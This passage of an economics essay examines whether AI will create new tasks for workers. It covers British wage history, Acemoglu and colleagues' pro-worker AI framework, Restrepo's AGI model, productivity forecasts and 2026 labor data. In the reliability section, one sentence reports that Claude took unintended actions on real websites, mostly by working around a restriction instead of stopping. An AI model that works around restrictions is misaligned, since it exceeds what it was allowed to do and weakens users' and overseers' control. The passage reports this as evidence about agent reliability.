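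Economic historians disagree about how long wages stagnated in Britain as a whole. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1983 that workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein, using new figures for earnings and prices, concluded in 1998 that the living standard of the average working-class family rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Robert Allen calculated in 2009 that output per worker grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages grew by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, wages grew by 123%, faster than output per worker.

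Historians also dispute the cause of the pause. In Allen's account, new technology raised the demand for capital, and wages recovered once investment caught up. This resembles Caselli and Manning's argument that wages rise once the supply of capital has adjusted. If Allen is right, the recovery did not require a change in the balance of power, but it took about two generations. Other historians emphasize the wars with France, rapid population growth and tariffs on imported grain.

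Acemoglu and Johnson credit the recovery to technologies such as railways, which created many new kinds of work, and to political reform and trade unions. But on Allen's figures, wages began to catch up in the 1840s, while few working-class men could vote before 1867 and unions gained secure legal status only in 1871. Workers' bargaining power may therefore do more to explain why the gains continued than why they began.

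### Objections to the book

Workers in rich countries now earn many times what workers earned in 1800, which might suggest that the bandwagon works eventually. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, who reviewed the book for the *Wall Street Journal* in 2023, attributes this growth to the freedom of ordinary people to try new ideas. She distrusts the book's proposal that the state help direct technology. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that people today are far better off than their ancestors, but argue that earlier generations secured these gains by organizing and challenging the choices of those in power. The rise in wages cannot settle this disagreement, because productivity, political rights and new kinds of work all grew over the same two centuries.

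The selection of cases is a larger weakness. Acemoglu and Johnson chose episodes that illustrate their argument, such as the cotton gin and the early textile mills, and these do not show how often new technology fails to help workers. A few clear failures refute the claim that the gains are automatic, but they do not establish that power decides the outcome, since the episodes differ in many other ways.

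In practice, it is also hard to know in advance which technologies will help workers, as the economist and blogger Noah Smith argued in a 2024 review. Lawrence Katz, a labor economist at Harvard, made a similar point in his comment on the tax paper by Acemoglu and colleagues. Self-driving trucks, which might look like so-so automation, might also make transport so much cheaper or faster that new markets open and jobs in short-haul trucking and logistics increase. Katz also cites French evidence that automation raised employment in industries facing foreign competition, where discouraging it could lead to job losses.

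Acemoglu and Johnson point to renewable energy as a precedent. Subsidies and regulation encouraged invention in solar and wind power, and costs fell sharply. This is good evidence that governments can change the direction of technology, but weaker evidence that they can steer it toward new tasks, because regulators cannot count the tasks a technology will eventually create the way they can measure a power plant's emissions.

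## Whether people will get the new tasks that AI creates

The hopeful view is that AI will displace workers and then give people new work, as earlier technologies did. This view has four premises: AI will leave some tasks to people, it will create new kinds of work, people will have the comparative advantage in that work, and displaced workers will be able to move into it.

The task model assumes, but does not derive, that people have a comparative advantage in new tasks, so in the model every new task goes to a person. This was a reasonable assumption about looms and welding robots, which do only what engineers built them to do. But an AI system that learns from examples might take over a new kind of work soon after people start doing it. That work would then add to output but employ people only briefly.

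### Reliability and the tasks AI leaves to people

In their 2026 paper on pro-worker AI, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI will usually be better at helping workers than at replacing them. Older software follows fixed rules, so it is dependable but can do only routine tasks. AI can improvise, which makes it useful for work that requires judgment but less reliable on its own. They argue that a tool must be nearly flawless to replace a worker, but not to help one. A stethoscope, for example, helps doctors diagnose patients even though it cannot detect most diseases. To illustrate the risk of leaving AI unsupervised, they mention an AI-run vending machine that customers talked into giving away PlayStations and stocking live fish.

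Firms employ people who make mistakes, so requiring AI to be nearly flawless is too strict. It matters more whether firms can find and correct its errors at low cost. Suppose a programmer who earns $50 an hour needs three hours for a task. An AI agent, which carries out tasks on its own, attempts it for $10 and succeeds half the time. The programmer spends half an hour checking the result and does the task by hand if the agent has failed. The average cost falls from $150 to $110, and the programmer's average time falls from three hours to two.

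Acemoglu told *MIT Technology Review*, in remarks the MIT Stone Center reprinted, that marketing agents as replacements for people is "a losing proposition." In the programmer's case, though, an agent that fails half the time still removes a third of the work. The argument also depends on how reliable agents are now, because a more reliable agent would need less checking. Acemoglu and colleagues consider the core tasks of teachers, health-care workers and craft workers unsuited to full automation "at least at present."

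The reliability argument is stronger where one mistake can do great harm or is hard to notice, as in aircraft repair. AI agents also sometimes do things that nobody asked for. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its AI model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Acemoglu suspects that AI companies are creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, describes Acemoglu's remedy as confining AI to safe domains. Gans objects that such limits would have prevented most current uses of AI and would leave experimentation to a few. If governments did adopt those limits, people would keep some tasks even where AI was cheaper.

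### Which technologies create new tasks

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five kinds of technology.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting: makes people better at their existing tasks | Electric cable stripper | Rises or falls | Roughly unchanged |
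| Capital-augmenting: makes machines better at their existing tasks | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Rises or falls | Roughly unchanged |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-leveling: lets less expert workers do the tasks of more expert ones | Pulse oximeter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for others | Rises or falls |
| Task-creating | Fiber optic cabling | Rises | Rises |

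Acemoglu and colleagues regard only task-creating technology as clearly pro-worker, because other kinds of technology can leave some workers worse off. A better cable stripper lets an electrician install more cable, but the electrician earns less if the price of installation falls by more than output rises. A pulse oximeter lets a medical technician read a patient's blood oxygen level, which used to take one person to draw the blood, another to analyze it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. Those workers may lose. Fiber optic cabling, by contrast, created demand for expertise that hardly anyone had, so newcomers had few existing experts to undercut.

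They illustrate the differences with three hypothetical tools for aircraft mechanics, a certified occupation with median pay of $79,000 in 2024:

- The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors to direct people with no specialized training. Airlines would no longer need to pay for a mechanic's expertise, and robots might later do the physical work too.
- The AMT Assistant suggests tests and repairs to trained mechanics and completes their paperwork. It helps them with rare and complex faults, but also lets novices compete with veterans.
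- AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Almost nobody does this work yet, so the newcomers take nothing from existing workers.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider only Liftoff unequivocally pro-worker and accept that such tools may be rare. But in this example, the growth of spaceflight creates the new tasks, and Liftoff only helps mechanics move into them. The example is better evidence that AI could retrain displaced workers than that it will generate new work.

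Acemoglu and colleagues' real-world examples are also inconclusive. Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, has a tool that helps electricians and engineers diagnose faults and write maintenance reports. Engineers reportedly finish these reports in half the time. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the tool to let workers take on harder assignments, which they count as new tasks, but they have no data on its effect on wages. At an event that The Hamilton Project summarized, Acemoglu said that AI could create many new tasks but that "this is not the direction that AI is going."

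Gans objects that the definition of pro-worker AI contains a paradox. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a technology that gives more people a capability makes that capability less scarce. Universal schooling did the same when it removed the premium earned by the few who could read and write, yet nobody calls schooling anti-worker. Gans also thinks that economists should identify what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution, before they promote some technologies over others.

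The paper already contains a partial answer to the paradox. Expertise can become both more common and more valuable if demand for it grows faster than supply, as happened with data science. Acemoglu and colleagues also say that a technology can be socially desirable without being pro-worker in their sense, which covers the case of schooling. They do name market failures, including the incentives of AI developers. But Gans is right that the definition gives little practical guidance, because it depends on wages that nobody can observe while designing a tool. For example, an AI aid for teachers might create more sophisticated teaching tasks, or it might let less-qualified people do the existing ones.

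### If computers can do all valuable work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, examines an economy in which people have no lasting advantage in any essential work. In his model, people or computers can do each kind of work:

X = L + Q/α

X is the amount of work done, L is human labor, Q is the computing resources used (compute), and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labor. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also assumes that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

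He then separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary.

Restrepo explains why comparative advantage cannot reserve bottleneck tasks for people. Even if computers were better at everything, people would be relatively better at something and could specialize in it. But the supply of human labor is fixed, so a bottleneck task that only people did would hold back the rest of the economy as compute grew. The task's value would rise until it became worthwhile to use compute for it too. The economy therefore eventually automates all bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside computers.

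From then on, no worker can earn more than the cost of the compute needed to do the same work. Suppose it takes 10 units of compute to replace a worker, and each unit produces $5,000 of output a year. The worker then earns $50,000 a year. If the economy has 10 units of compute per worker, output per worker is $100,000 and the labor share is 50%. With 990 units per worker, output per worker is $5 million and the labor share is 1%, but the wage is still $50,000. Supplementary work that firms leave to people pays even less than this cap, since firms would otherwise automate it.

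Total wages are nevertheless at least as high as before AGI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always withdraw from the AGI economy and produce as people did before, so in a competitive market they must earn at least as much as they would produce on their own. This holds for workers as a whole, but particular groups can lose. If advances in algorithms set the pace of automation, a worker's pay drops suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that required that worker's skill.

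Inventing new tasks does not stop the labor share from falling in this model, because Restrepo assumes that computers can do all productive work, including work nobody has thought of yet. In the 2018 model, firms automate everything only if capital stays cheap enough relative to wages. In this one, the labor share tends to zero because of Restrepo's assumptions about AI and compute. His result shows how much the hopeful view depends on a lasting human advantage, but it is not evidence that the advantage will disappear. Restrepo discloses that he has served on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

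In *Discussion*, a commentary on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute can replace all human work. Spectators, for instance, value athletes partly for being human. Restrepo responds to a similar point about therapists by saying that enough compute might make up for the missing human touch. If he is wrong, the labor share need not vanish. For example, if people always spent a fifth of their income on services they would accept only from other people, and nearly all of that money went to the workers, the labor share could not fall much below 20%.

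Thompson and colleagues also question whether workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute, but today's workers already use computers and earn more because of them, so a move from today's partial automation to full automation could lower their pay. Restrepo acknowledges that scarce materials such as rare earths also weaken the guarantee, because workers who withdrew from the AGI economy would have to compete with it for those materials.

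Another objection is that growth in compute has slowed. The performance of microprocessors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Thompson and colleagues add that some abilities may require enormous amounts of compute. They cite ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, on which the best AI score was 16% and the human average was 62%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8%, in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, the organization behind the test. The cost of compute could still delay automation for years after it becomes technically possible.

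### Acemoglu's forecasts

Restrepo's model gives no dates. Acemoglu has made a forecast for the next ten years, and it is much more modest. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated the gain in total factor productivity by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. He assumed that AI could do or assist with about 20% of tasks, that using it would be worthwhile for 23% of those within ten years, and that it would cut their total cost by about 14%:

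0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66%

This is the gain for the whole decade, or less than 0.07% a year. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put higher values into the same formula and obtained a median estimate of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times as much, with a range of 0.07 to 1.24. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* attributes the disagreement to these input assumptions.

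Two of Acemoglu's inputs now look low. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where firms often have to build a separate system for each use. Language models need much less adaptation. The 20% reflects what people expected of AI before agents could do hours of work on their own. Doubling both inputs would raise the ten-year gain to about 2.6%, which is still small compared with many predictions about AI.

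Acemoglu's forecast also implies that AI would be so-so automation if firms used it only to replace people. He assumed savings on labor costs of about 27%, so workers cost about 1.4 times as much as the AI. In the earlier worked example, the wage bill starts to grow only when workers cost about five times as much.

Acemoglu returned to the forecast in an essay, "Will AI replace workers? Not if we build it right", in *People & Technology* (2026), the first issue of The Humanist Review, a magazine from Microsoft's AI division. Huxiu published a Chinese translation, *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). Acemoglu recalls estimating two years earlier that within ten years AI would replace no more than 5% of human work and raise GDP by about 1.5%. He expected that by 2030 AI would be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20% of the economy's work. Based on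 how electricity and computers spread, he thought firms would actually automate about a quarter of that work in ten years.

Acemoglu admits that the models have since improved much faster than he expected. He still expects slow effects because few applications have changed how firms produce things. He compares AI with speech recognition, which he has relied on since injuring his arms in 1997. The software was already about 95% accurate, but after its maker was sold and the buyer went bankrupt, the version for personal computers barely improved in two decades. This example shows that useful applications can lag far behind the underlying technology, but it is weaker evidence about AI because several wealthy AI companies compete for the same customers.

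Current data cannot show which forecast is right. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, compared with average growth of about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The difference is close to Aghion and Bunel's median, but output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment, and they have been investing heavily in AI. Acemoglu's predicted gain is too small to detect in a single year's figures.

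### Displacement and new tasks in 2026

The best evidence of displacement so far concerns young workers. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement, and Brynjolfsson sees "no sign of economy-wide job destruction," according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, the news site Head Topics reported in November. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak market for young workers explains part of the decline there.

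Employment figures can miss displacement that happens inside jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. The labor share would reflect such a change. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to the *International Business Times*, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The framework predicts a falling labor share if automation is ahead of new tasks. But the decline began long before modern AI, and high profits at AI suppliers would lower the labor share even if no worker had lost a task.

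Even if AI creates well-paid new work, displaced workers may find it hard to enter, because the work pays well when it requires expertise that few people have. Acemoglu and colleagues compare school crossing guards, who earn about $40,000 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000. Anyone can learn to be a crossing guard within days, while a controller needs years of training. AI could shorten such training, but if it did so for everyone, the new expertise would soon lose some of its pay premium. After 1980, new work for people without a college education was mostly in low-paid services, so there is little recent precedent for displaced workers moving into better-paid work.

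None of the 2026 figures measures new tasks. Employment growth is a poor substitute because it may come from more of the same kinds of work. Amazon created over 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, but most were in warehouses and delivery and required little new expertise. Statistical agencies are also slow to recognize new occupations. The title "data scientist" dates from 2008, but US agencies did not recognize the occupation until 2018. By 2024, 246,000 people worked as data scientists, with median pay of $113,000. With a similar delay, an occupation that AI created in 2025 might not appear in official statistics until the mid-2030s.
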